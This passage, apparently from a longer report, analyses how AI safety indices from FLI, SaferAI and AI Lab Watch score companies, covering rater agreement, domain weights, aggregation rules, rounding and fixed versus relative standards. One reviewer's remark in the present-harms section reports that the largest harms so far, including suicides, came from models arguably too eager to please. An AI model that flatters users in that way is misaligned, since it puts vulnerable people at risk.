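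A change in the panel can also look like a change in the companies. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, joined the panel for the 2026 edition. If five reviewers give a company an average of 2.0 and a sixth joins and gives it 1.0, the average falls to 1.83, and a C becomes a C- under FLI's apparent practice of rounding down. Nothing FLI has published indicates that Trager is stricter or more lenient than the others, but readers who follow FLI's trend arrows can't rule out such an effect.

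SaferAI faces a version of the same problem, because a different researcher did the first scoring for governance. A company that matched the best score on every governance criterion would get 75%, compared with 39% to 54% in the other three dimensions. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still new. A more generous first scorer could produce the same pattern. The median company's governance score is some evidence against this, since it is 20%, in line with the other dimensions. But the paper's consistency check was between companies, so it wouldn't necessarily have caught a difference between dimensions.

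### How much do raters agree?

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two people independently gave the same score. In their study of the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues reported 75.6% for their yes-or-no indicators. That number flatters the scorers, because two people who tossed coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

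$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means the scorers did no better than chance, and 1 means they always agreed. The average company in the White House study got a point on 53% of the indicators. If each scorer also awarded points 53% of the time, they would have agreed by chance on about 0.53² + 0.47² = 50% of the scores. Kappa is then (0.756 − 0.502)/(1 − 0.502), or about 0.51, which researchers conventionally call moderate. Reviewers who choose their own weights and give a whole domain one letter grade would probably agree less.

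Exact agreement is the wrong test for letter grades because it treats a B and a B- as no closer than an A and an F. A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and the intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in grades reflects differences between the companies. It also matters whether the measure penalises differences in severity between reviewers. If one reviewer gives four companies an A, B, C and D, and another gives them a B, C, D and F, the two never agree on a grade but rank the companies identically. The difference in severity doesn't affect the ranking, but it leaves open whether any company deserves an A.

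In their accounts of how they grade, neither FLI nor SaferAI reports how closely graders agree. FLI could calculate and publish a figure for each domain without revealing who gave which grade, but outsiders can't calculate one because the individual grades are confidential. SaferAI never had two independent scores to compare, because one person made each initial score and reviewers then checked it. People who see an existing number also tend to stay close to it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, and they published their reasons so that readers could judge for themselves. An outsider could measure agreement by having two people redo a hundred of SaferAI's 780 scores from the same frameworks, without seeing the originals, and comparing their scores with each other and with SaferAI's.

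### Does research on formulas settle the question?

Psychologists have compared experts with formulas for decades. Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical rules predicted the same things, such as how students or patients would fare. In almost all of them, the rules did at least as well as the clinicians. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, combined 136 such studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33–47% of the studies and experts in 6–16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

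This doesn't settle the question in SaferAI's favour, because Meehl and Grove could check every prediction against what happened, such as whether a student passed or failed. Nobody has a comparable outcome for AI safety, since the disasters that frameworks are meant to prevent haven't occurred and smaller incidents are a poor guide. A rater could try lesser outcomes, such as whether high-scoring companies later break fewer commitments, but with nine companies the correlation would have to be above about 0.67 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level.

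SaferAI's formula also differs from most of the formulas in those studies, which got their weights from what had predicted success in past cases. Stelling and colleagues set SaferAI's weights according to their own view of what matters for risk management, so the formula applies expert judgment made in advance. A company can also read SaferAI's checklists and write its next framework to match, whereas patients don't usually change their symptoms to suit a formula.

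The finding about consistency does carry over, because consistency can be checked without an outcome. A formula always produces the same result from the same inputs, whereas a reviewer who weighs nine indicators in her head may weigh them differently for the seventh company than for the first. The research also separates collecting information from combining it. Formulas were better at combining information, but people often supplied it. A rater can therefore use experts to judge each practice and a formula to combine their judgments.

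Meehl accepted that judgment should sometimes overrule a formula, for example when the formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema but someone knows he has just broken his leg. FLI's Current Harms sheet probably contains such an exception. One part of Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark tests for social bias with questions that have three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 0.33. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00, probably because scoring requires an exact match and the software failed to recognise the form of Gemini's answers. Averaging all five parts of the benchmark would give Gemini 0.70, but the sheet shows 0.87, the average of the other four.

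Leaving out the zero was sensible, but the sheet included Mistral's score of 0.14 on the same test, which is also far worse than guessing. Mistral's average is 0.67 with that score and about 0.8 without it. A zero is a more obvious sign of a fault than 0.14, so there may have been a reason to treat them differently, but none is stated in the sheet. The gap between the two companies is 0.20, and treating both scores the same way would make it much smaller.

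A good rater would use fixed criteria but let experts make exceptions, requiring a written reason and applying the same exception to every company in the same position. In ordinary cases, two people should score each indicator independently, and a published formula should combine the scores. Experts are most useful in writing the criteria and judging whether a commitment would reduce risk, which a checklist of commitments can't establish. If they think the formula has produced the wrong grade, they can change the grade, as long as the rater prints the original beside the new one.

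## How should separate risk areas be combined into one score?

FLI's reviewers gave Anthropic a B+ for Information Sharing and a D+ for Existential Safety. To combine those grades, a rater has to decide how much a company's openness should make up for a weak plan to control future systems. Every method of combining domains sets this trade-off, including a plain average, which many people consider neutral.

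### A weight is an exchange rate

People usually read a weight as a measure of importance. In an average it is something more specific. If domain *i* has weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, raising the score there by one point raises the total by *w<sub>i</sub>* points. A company that loses one point in domain *j* can therefore get back to its old total by gaining

$$\frac{w_j}{w_i}$$

points in domain *i*. With equal weights the ratio is 1, so an extra grade point for Information Sharing exactly cancels a lost one for Existential Safety. If a rater gave Existential Safety 30% of the total and Information Sharing 10%, a company would need three extra points for sharing information, the distance from a D to an A, to cancel one lost point on existential safety.

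The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building country rankings by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses the term compensability for letting a high score in one area offset a low score in another. According to the handbook, many builders choose weights to express importance but then use them in a formula that treats them as trade-offs. Most composite indicators use equal weights, which may only mean that the builders lacked the knowledge or agreement to choose others.

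The effect of equal weighting also depends on how the rater groups the items. The Future of Life Institute gives each of its six domains a sixth of the total, whether the domain has four indicators or ten. If reviewers weighed the indicators within each domain evenly, each one in Existential Safety would count for 4.2% of the total and each one in Information Sharing for 1.7%. Weighting all 37 indicators equally would instead give Information Sharing 27% of the total and Existential Safety 11%, so signing pledges and publishing documents would count more than twice as much as preparing for systems that exceed human abilities.

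SaferAI gives each of its four dimensions a weight of 25%, and Anthropic's first place depends on that choice. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 14 points on risk governance and 3 on risk treatment, but trails by 6 and 7 points on the other two dimensions. If governance counted for 19% and the other three dimensions for 27% each, OpenAI would move just ahead.

AI Lab Watch is the only one of the three whose weights openly reflect a view about which dangers matter most. Stein-Perlman set them largely by importance for safety and told readers that he worries about powerful AI causing an existential catastrophe. His weights could affect the results a good deal. In the planning category, which covers preparing for dangerous capabilities that arrive soon, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 14%, and no other company more than 1%. Someone who thought planning was most of what safety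 requires would put Google DeepMind first.

### Recomputing the Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute published these grades in July 2026:

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
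| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

Anyone can try other weights by converting the letter grades back into grade points. The results below are approximate because each letter covers a range of scores. If FLI rounds down, a C+ could be anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and an F anything below 0.7. Totals calculated from the letters are therefore all lower than the published ones, by 0.06 points for Google DeepMind and 0.31 for Z.ai. These differences are enough to reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 points apart in the published table.

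| Company | Equal weights | Current Harms left out | Current Harms worth half | Existential Safety worth half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.52 | 2.61 | 2.05 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.06 | 1.78 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.94 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.48 | 1.09 | 0.41 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.34 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
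| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep the same ranks in every column. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in all six domains, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is better than Meta's. When one company matches or beats another in every domain, no set of weights can reverse their order.

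The letter grades don't show one exception. FLI reports that OpenAI leads Anthropic in Risk Assessment, although both have a C+ there. If FLI rounds down, the lead is less than 0.4 points. Even at that limit, with the other five domains weighted equally, Risk Assessment would need about 57% of the total weight for OpenAI to overtake Anthropic.

Below the top three, the ranking depends almost entirely on the Current Harms domain. xAI has an F there, largely because of reports that people used its Grok model to produce sexual images of minors. Without that domain, xAI would probably pass both Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, though the possible ranges of their unrounded scores overlap. Based on the published totals, the average over the other five domains is between 0.64 and 0.78 for xAI, 0.64 and 0.70 for Alibaba Cloud, and 0.66 and 0.72 for Z.ai.

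Alibaba Cloud passes Meta only if Current Harms makes up more than about 39% of the total score. Based on the letter grades, Alibaba Cloud is 1.0 points ahead in that domain and an average of 0.64 behind in the other five, and 0.64/(1.0 + 0.64) is 0.39. The exact scores behind the letters could put the true threshold anywhere from 38% to 49%. A rater would have to weight Current Harms two or three times as heavily as FLI does for the two companies to change places.

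### Why only one domain moves the ranking

Scores in the five domains other than Current Harms mostly rise and fall together. Across the nine companies, the letter grades in any two of these domains have a correlation between 0.85 and 0.97, where 1 means that they move exactly in step. Current Harms has a correlation of only 0.60 to 0.79 with each of the five. Shifting weight from Safety Frameworks to Governance & Accountability, for example, therefore changes very little, and equal weighting in practice gives five-sixths of the total to something like a general level of documented safety effort.

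The OECD handbook warns that combining closely correlated indicators may count the same thing twice. The Future of Life Institute's index contains at least one clear case of this. The institute reports that the four companies without a safety framework got some credit in the Safety Frameworks domain for signing safety commitments, and signing them also earns credit in Information Sharing.

A correlation between two domains doesn't prove that an index counts the same thing twice. In the handbook's example, an index of e-business, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website have a correlation of 0.88, and the handbook leaves open whether they measure one thing or two. Testing a model for dangerous abilities and protecting whistleblowers are different activities, but their scores may be correlated because well-staffed companies do both, or because a reviewer who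 admires a company in one domain tends to score it generously in the next. Nine companies are too few to tell from the scores which explanation is right.

### When strengths shouldn't cancel weaknesses

An ordinary average assumes that each domain contributes independently of the others. In the OECD handbook's counterexample, several acidifying pollutants together harm plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. AI safety practices probably interact too. A test for hacking ability reduces risk only if a bad result leads someone to act. FLI's reviewers found no procedure at xAI that links a breach of its thresholds to a decision about releasing the model. Better tests alone would therefore do little for safety there, but they would raise xAI's average as much as any other developer's.

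The geometric mean makes it harder for a company to compensate for a weak domain. Instead of adding the scores, the rater multiplies them, with the weights as powers:

$$G = \prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,w_i}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

With six equally weighted scores, the geometric mean is the sixth root of their product. The OECD handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all of them. Both have an ordinary average of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

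The formula also affects which domains a company has most reason to improve. Under FLI's equal weights, Anthropic would gain 0.17 points overall from one more grade point in any domain, so a company that cared only about its score would improve whichever domain was easiest. Under a geometric mean, one more point in Existential Safety, Anthropic's weakest domain, would add 0.24, compared with 0.11 for Information Sharing, its strongest.

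A lowest-score rule goes further and uses the company's worst domain score as its total. It suits cases where any one failure is enough to cause disaster, as with a bank vault that has one thin wall. SaferAI does the opposite on a few criteria, where it takes the higher of two scores.

Here is how the three rules treat the leading companies, using FLI's letters and SaferAI's dimension scores:

| Company and source | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
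|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, FLI | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI, FLI | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind, FLI | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.0 |
| The other six, FLI | 0.12 to 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, SaferAI | 34% | 32.4% | 21% |
| OpenAI, SaferAI | 33% | 33.0% | 28% |

OpenAI ranks first in SaferAI's ratings under both alternatives, because its four scores are closer together (28% to 38%, against 21% to 49% for Anthropic). SaferAI's choice to add rather than multiply is therefore enough to change which company leads.

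With FLI's grades, the geometric mean gives six companies a score of zero, because each has at least one F and an F counts as zero. Meta, with five passing grades, ties with Mistral, which has one. Much of this comes from the grading scale. An F covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7, and the published totals show that some of the F averages must be above zero. If an F counted as 0.35, the middle of its range, Meta would get 0.99 and Mistral 0.39, and all nine companies would be in the same order as in the equal-weights column. A rater who wants a geometric mean needs a scale on which zero means a complete absence of what is being graded, and graders who can reliably distinguish that from a very small amount.

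The lowest-score rule gives Anthropic and OpenAI the same score on FLI's letter grades, although Anthropic has the better grade in four domains and the same grade in the other two. It would give neither company credit for improving in any domain except Existential Safety. It also lets the harshest group of reviewers determine every company's total.

A third group of rules compares companies two at a time and counts who wins more domains, ignoring the size of the differences. On FLI's letter grades, xAI beats Z.ai by two domains to one, with three ties, even though Current Harms keeps its full weight. xAI's F against Z.ai's C- in that domain counts as one loss, the same as Z.ai's D- against xAI's D on Safety Frameworks. Counting wins prevents a company from earning a good total through one very high score, but here it also hides the most serious finding about xAI.

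A cap is a gentler way to limit how far strong domains can make up for weak ones. A rater could keep the average but let no company score more than one grade point above its worst domain. Applied to FLI's published scores, this would lower Anthropic from 2.66 to 2.3, Google DeepMind from 2.01 to 2.0, and Meta from 1.32 to 1.0, and leave OpenAI at 2.28. A company below its cap would still gain from improving in any domain, and readers could see which weakness was holding a company down. The cap is arbitrary, as is letting strong domains make up for weak ones without limit.

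### Should catastrophic risk count for more?

The argument for weighting catastrophic risk heavily starts from the size of the harm. Stelling and colleagues point out that aviation and other dangerous industries became safer by learning from accidents, but that some AI harms, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over autonomous systems, might be global or irreversible and leave no second chance. If so, a company's poor preparation for them is a worse fault than any that a privacy indicator can measure. The Future of Life Institute justifies its Existential Safety domain on the related ground that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly ask companies for a strategy on existential risk.

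How much weight catastrophic risk should get relative to present harms depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Suppose present harms from AI cause 10,000 deaths over some period, and a catastrophe would cause 100 million. Someone who puts the chance of the catastrophe at 1% expects a million deaths from it, a hundred times the present toll. Someone who puts it at 0.001% expects 1,000, a tenth of the present toll. Two people with the same values could therefore want weights that differ by a factor of a thousand.

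Weights should also reflect how well a domain's scores distinguish between companies, and Existential Safety does this poorly because six of the nine companies have an F in it. Raising its share to half of FLI's total lowers every company's score without changing the order, as the last column of the recomputed table shows. Anthropic's total, calculated from the letter grades, would fall from a C+ to a C, and Meta's from a D to an F. The lower totals may describe the industry's preparedness more fairly, but they don't help a reader choose between companies.

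FLI also counts catastrophic risk outside its Existential Safety domain. Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks are largely about severe risks, so the three domains already make up half of the total score, against a sixth for Current Harms. The index therefore leans further towards extreme risks than the Existential Safety domain alone suggests.

### The case for present harms

People who want more weight on present harms can argue that the evidence for them is better, because the harms have already happened, some victims have been identified, and courts are examining several of the cases. The Current Harms domain also mostly grades outcomes, so it is less open to the objection that a company merely writes good policies. One FLI reviewer complained that the usual focus in risk assessment is "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". Another noted that the largest harms so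 far, including suicides, came from models that were arguably too eager to please, which is a different failure from the one that much existential-safety research tries to prevent.

Some raters leave out potential future harms. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, assesses AI products only by their current effect on children. That is reasonable for a parent deciding whether to allow a chatbot in the house, but it would be a poor guide for a government deciding whether a company can safely train a much more capable model.

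However, the Current Harms domain of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is not reliable enough to weight heavily. Four of its nine indicators are benchmarks, and reviewers described passing them as "basic functionality". FLI concedes that the domain probably understates actual harm, because the erosion of people's independent thinking, effects on education, and environmental damage are hard to measure. Raising the domain's weight would reward Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai mainly for good test results, which don't show that fewer people have been harmed.

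How indicators are weighted within a domain can matter more than how the domain itself is weighted. FLI's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its model and an air strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the system had been used, and argued that the use broke none of the company's rules because a human made the final decision. Military use is one of nine indicators in the Current Harms domain, which is one of six domains. If a reviewer weighted them all evenly, military use would make up less than 2% of the overall grade, and Anthropic still has the best Current Harms grade of the nine companies. Whether that is right depends on how strong one finds the reported link, though an average would be a strange way to record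 the link if it were established.

Some harms may therefore belong outside the average. Common Sense Media adds a separate layer to its assessment for "Red Lines", which it defines as failures that can do extreme and often irreversible damage to a child. A rater of companies could similarly list a few findings that cap the overall grade regardless of the other scores, such as a confirmed mass-casualty event or the release of a model that the company's own tests showed to be dangerous. The rater would need to write the list before collecting evidence and hold each finding to a high standard of proof, because one mistaken finding would do more damage than any mistaken weight.

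### Should there be a total at all?

The OECD handbook describes a long-running dispute between aggregators and non-aggregators. Aggregators think that a single figure can capture something real and that it attracts journalists and, through them, policy makers. Non-aggregators would stop after publishing a good set of indicators, because they regard the weights as arbitrary. The handbook takes no side, but it lists the risk that a total may hide serious failings in some dimensions.

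Several groups that study AI companies have not given them overall scores. The UK's AI Safety Institute, METR and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have all described the common elements of safety frameworks without scoring them, and Alaga and colleagues advised against combining the seven grades in their rubric. Stein-Perlman, however, published overall percentages despite his doubts about them.

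FLI's experience suggests that journalists will notice a single domain if its grades are bad enough. Kulp (2025), covering the Winter 2025 edition, found the existential safety line perhaps the most glaring part of the report card, with Ds and Fs for every company. The eWeek headline on the next edition instead reported that no major lab had done better than a C+ overall, which told readers less about what was wrong.

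Dropping the total would leave readers to weight the areas themselves. FLI gives each company six letter grades, and anyone writing a short article would average them by eye or pick the one that suited the story. If a report publishes a total and its weights, readers can at least dispute the weights. A total also helps a reader who has to make one decision about a company and has no time to assess individual areas such as watermarking.

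FLI could make its weights easier to defend without much extra work. The OECD handbook describes a budget method in which each expert distributes a fixed number of points among the indicators, which it describes as suitable for up to ten or twelve items. FLI has six domains and seven reviewers who already know them. The handbook warns that experts may give points to whatever they think most urgently needs attention rather than what matters most, and reviewers who have just failed six companies on Existential Safety might well do that. They should allocate their points before they see the evidence, and FLI should publish each allocation, anonymously if necessary.

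It should also print the domain averages to two decimal places, as it already does for the totals. Readers who disagree with the weights could then apply their own and check whether xAI really passes Alibaba Cloud when Current Harms is left out.

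## Should companies be graded against a fixed standard or against each other?

A score of 2.66 or 34% means little until the reader knows what to compare it with. An absolute standard is a fixed description of adequate practice, so every company can pass or every company can fail. Relative grading compares the companies with each other, so some company always ranks first, even if all of them do badly.

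SaferAI's scores for twelve safety frameworks lead to very different grades under a fixed standard and a relative one. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest score, 34%. Every company would fail under common American exam cut-offs of 90% for an A, 80% for a B, 70% for a C and 60% for a D. If each score were first divided by the highest one, two companies would get an A.

| Company | Score | Letter on the fixed scale | Share of the best score | Letter on the curve |
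|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | F | 100% | A |
| OpenAI | 33% | F | 97% | A |
| G42 | 24% | F | 71% | C |
| Meta | 21% | F | 62% | D |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | F | 59% | F |
| Microsoft and Amazon | 18% | F | 53% | F |
| Cohere | 8% | F | 24% | F |

Both methods rank the companies in the same order. But on a curve, a company's letter grade also depends on other companies' frameworks. If SaferAI had left Anthropic out, OpenAI would have the top score, and Google DeepMind would move from 59% to 61% and pass. If Anthropic had raised its score to 50%, OpenAI's unchanged framework would drop from an A to a D (33/50 = 66%).

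Grading companies against each other is enough for an engineer choosing between two job offers, but a government deciding whether the most careful developer is careful enough needs a fixed standard. Under relative grading, the best company gets the top grade even if the whole industry is careless.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) tells its reviewers to grade against absolute standards. But the reviewers see the evidence on all nine companies at once, and their published comments often make comparisons. The panel called Alibaba's benchmark results "stronger than expected", Anthropic's framework "comparatively detailed", and Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers. Outsiders can't tell how much such comparisons affected the grades. FLI could find out by giving a few extra reviewers the evidence on only one company and checking whether their grades match the panel's.

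### Where a fixed standard comes from

SaferAI's 65 criteria come from a risk management framework that Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025, which adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Stelling and colleagues call the criteria an "aspirational benchmark" and say that they don't describe current or even achievable practice in AI. They chose this benchmark because regulators and investors may expect a safety framework to give the same assurance as its equivalent in those industries.

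Those industries had decades to develop their methods, so on some criteria a low score may only show that AI companies are new to this. For example, nobody has an established way to state how many deaths from an AI-assisted pandemic a company is prepared to risk, or to show that it has stayed under that limit. Other criteria need no new science. Banks commonly have a committee of managers responsible for risk, but nine of the twelve AI companies scored 0% for having one.

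Expert opinion is the second source. FLI's letter grades have written descriptions, and the reviewers decide what those descriptions require of an AI company today. Experts can ask for things that no other industry has needed, such as a plan for controlling systems more capable than the people who run them. But part of the standard exists only in the reviewers' heads, where it can shift without anyone noticing. The two sources overlap. Stelling and colleagues report that many of their criteria match practices that Schuett and colleagues (2023) had found to have broad support among experts.

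A rater could also grade against the law. A company can hardly call a legal duty unreasonable, and the rater doesn't have to defend a standard of its own. For each domain, the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers the relevant provisions of the EU's Code of Practice and three American state laws, but only as background. In the Winter 2025 index, it explained that the codes overlap, differ in legal force, and leave out some high-stakes areas. Its reviewers still found that the companies fell short of the EU Code, for example on independent oversight and measurable thresholds.

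Legal standards have two further problems. They tend to set a minimum, and California's SB 53 fines a company for breaking its own framework, which the company can write cautiously. They also aren't always fixed. The EU Code calls for model evaluations that are at least "state-of-the-art", which depends on what the best developers and testers are doing, so that part of the Code is a relative standard.

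### Six Fs in one domain

If a standard is far above what any company does, most scores end up close together at the bottom. FLI's scale has 13 grades, from A+ to F, but in the Existential Safety domain of its Summer 2026 index, the panel used only three of them and gave six of the nine companies an F. The Winter 2025 edition had three Ds and five Fs in that domain. Across all six domains of the Summer 2026 index, 18 of the 54 grades are Fs and none is an A.

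When many companies get the lowest possible grade, the grades can't show differences between them or improvement by any one of them. This is called a floor effect. FLI lists Meta's provisions on loss of control among the industry's constructive attempts, but Meta still got an F, as it had six months earlier. Anyone who saw only the letter grades would think nothing had changed.

If FLI rounds down, every average below 0.7 becomes an F, so a company can also get an F when most reviewers gave it a passing grade. For example, if three of five reviewers give a company a D and the other two give it an F, its average is 0.6 and it gets an F.

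A rater can reduce the problem by publishing numerical scores as well as letter grades. FLI's Winter 2025 report gave both in its domain chapters, so readers could see that DeepSeek's F for Safety Frameworks was 0.55 and not zero. The equivalent tables in the Summer 2026 report have only letters. Finer steps at the bottom of the scale also help, which is why SaferAI gives 10% for a bare mention.

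No scale can distinguish between companies when none of them does what a criterion asks. Stelling and colleagues gave nine of the twelve companies 0% on committing to look for previously unknown kinds of risk, and none of the others more than 10%. All twelve scored 0% on committing not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. A criterion on which every company scores zero can't affect the ranking, so a rater who only wanted to rank companies could drop it. But it may be one of the most useful results for a regulator, because it shows what the whole industry lacks. The low scores in Existential Safety may be just as accurate, but six Fs don't show that the six companies are equally unprepared.

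### The peer ceiling

SaferAI's answer to low scores is to report how well a company could do by copying its rivals. For each criterion, Stelling and colleagues take the highest score that any company achieved, and then combine those scores with the usual weights:

$$C = \sum_{j} w_j \max_i s_{ij}$$

Here *s<sub>ij</sub>* is company *i*'s score on criterion *j*, *w<sub>j</sub>* is the criterion's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The result, *C*, is the peer ceiling. The four criteria on decision-making show how it works:

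| Criterion | Anthropic | Highest score | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owners for risks | 50% | 75% | Microsoft |
| Management risk committee | 0% | 90% | G42 |
| Rules for go/no-go decisions | 75% | 75% | Anthropic and five others |
| Escalation procedures | 50% | 75% | NVIDIA |
| Average, if weighted equally | 44% | 79% | No single company |

Across all 65 criteria, the ceiling is 54%, three times the median score of 18%. The ceiling is a relative standard on an absolute scale, because its scores come from fixed checklists but it measures only what competitors have already written down.

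The ceiling is the score a company would get by matching the strongest commitment any company has made on each criterion. Anthropic's 34% is 20 points below it. Those 20 points are for commitments that at least one other company has made, and the remaining 46 are for commitments that no company has made in full. The split varies by subject. In risk governance, where the ceiling is 75%, most of what a typical framework lacks appears in some other company's framework. In risk analysis and evaluation, where the ceiling is 39%, most of what is missing appears in no company's framework.

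The ceiling is only a rough guide to what is possible. It depends on how finely the rater divides the subject, and falls to 38% if the rater takes the best score in each of the four dimensions instead of on each criterion. Scoring errors also tend to inflate it, because a mark that is too generous is more likely to be the highest. Adding more companies can raise it but never lower it, and 16 of the 65 top scores come from companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Stelling and colleagues concede that companies further from the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

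A ceiling set by the highest score in the sample is sometimes too low. No company in SaferAI's sample promises not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, so the ceiling for that criterion is zero, even though keeping such a promise requires no new technique. FLI's Winter 2025 reviewers credited Z.ai with letting outside evaluators publish their results without censorship, but Z.ai had no published framework for SaferAI to score, so its practice couldn't raise the ceiling.

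### Where one grade ends and the next begins

When a rater gives letter grades, the cut-offs can matter as much as the standard. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes 4.3, 4.0, 3.7 and so on as grade boundaries, which suggests that a company must reach a number to earn its letter, but its account of the grading gives no rounding rule. In Winter 2025, FLI fairly clearly rounded down. All 24 domain scores it printed for Risk Assessment, Current Harms and Safety Frameworks fit that rule, and 12 of them don't fit rounding to the nearest grade. For instance, DeepSeek scored 1.67 for Current Harms and got a D+, although a C- is worth 1.7.

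In the Summer 2026 index, rounding to the nearest grade would change six of the nine overall letters:

| Company | Score | Published letter | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
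| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

One of FLI's main findings depends on this choice. FLI argued that inadequate safety is a global problem because three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. Under the other rule, only Mistral fails, by 0.02 points. Scores would still be poor in all three regions, but FLI could no longer cite a failing company in each.

Journalists mostly repeat the letter grades. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that no company scored above a C+. In the South Korean daily Seoul Shinmun, 민's *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (2026) listed both OpenAI and Google DeepMind at a C, though OpenAI was 0.27 points ahead. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story, said all nine companies are failing on existential threats, but three of them had a D+ or a D, which are poor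 grades but not failing ones.

A small change in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI went from 2.31 (C+) in Winter 2025 to 2.28 (C) in Summer 2026, and FLI printed a downward arrow beside the new grade. Google DeepMind lost 0.07 points and Alibaba Cloud 0.11, but neither got an arrow because neither crossed a grade boundary. If five reviewers grade each domain, three of them marking OpenAI one step lower in a single domain would account for its entire 0.03-point drop. The panel also changed between the two editions, with two members leaving and one joining. One passage of FLI's text still gives OpenAI's 2.28 a C+, probably left over from an almost identical sentence in the Winter 2025 report.

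Rounding down is defensible because a company that has nearly reached a standard hasn't reached it, and a rater may prefer to be strict about safety. Whichever rule a rater picks, it should state the rule and decide how large a change must be to get an arrow. If reviewers typically differ from their panel's average by 0.7 points, and five of them grade each of six domains independently, the overall score has a standard error of about 0.13, which is much larger than a change of 0.03.

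### Should the standard rise with the models?

The case for raising a fixed standard over time is that the danger grows as models become more capable. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Opus 4.7 that the latest models have saturated nearly all of its tests based on hacking contests. A company that ran the same tests in 2024 and 2026 learned much less the second time, so an indicator that still gave it full marks would overstate how well it understood its model. Similarly, security that was adequate for a model that could write simple malware may be inadequate for one that can find unknown flaws in every major operating system.

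Raising the standard, however, makes scores from different years no longer comparable. Wan and colleagues rewrote the Foundation Model Transparency Index for 2025 partly because developers had begun to get their training data in new ways, and 12 of its 100 indicators now cover how companies acquire data. The average score fell from 58 to 41, and no one can say exactly how much of the drop comes from the new questions. A rising standard can also make an improving company look worse. If a company met 50 of 100 requirements last year and meets 60 of 125 this year, its score drops from 50% to 48%.

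When the indicators change, companies' relative results are easier to compare across editions than their scores. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions of the transparency index, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. All six faced the same new indicators, so these shifts are easier to interpret than the fall in the average score, although the new indicators may have suited some companies more than others.

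A rater can avoid part of the difficulty by fixing the level of risk instead of the list of measures. A requirement to keep serious harms mostly under control can stay the same for years, even as newer models make it harder to meet. A list that requires "a test for hacking ability" has to be rewritten whenever the tests become too easy. But nobody can measure the remaining risk precisely, so a risk-based standard relies heavily on experts, and companies will find it harder to know in advance what would earn a better grade.

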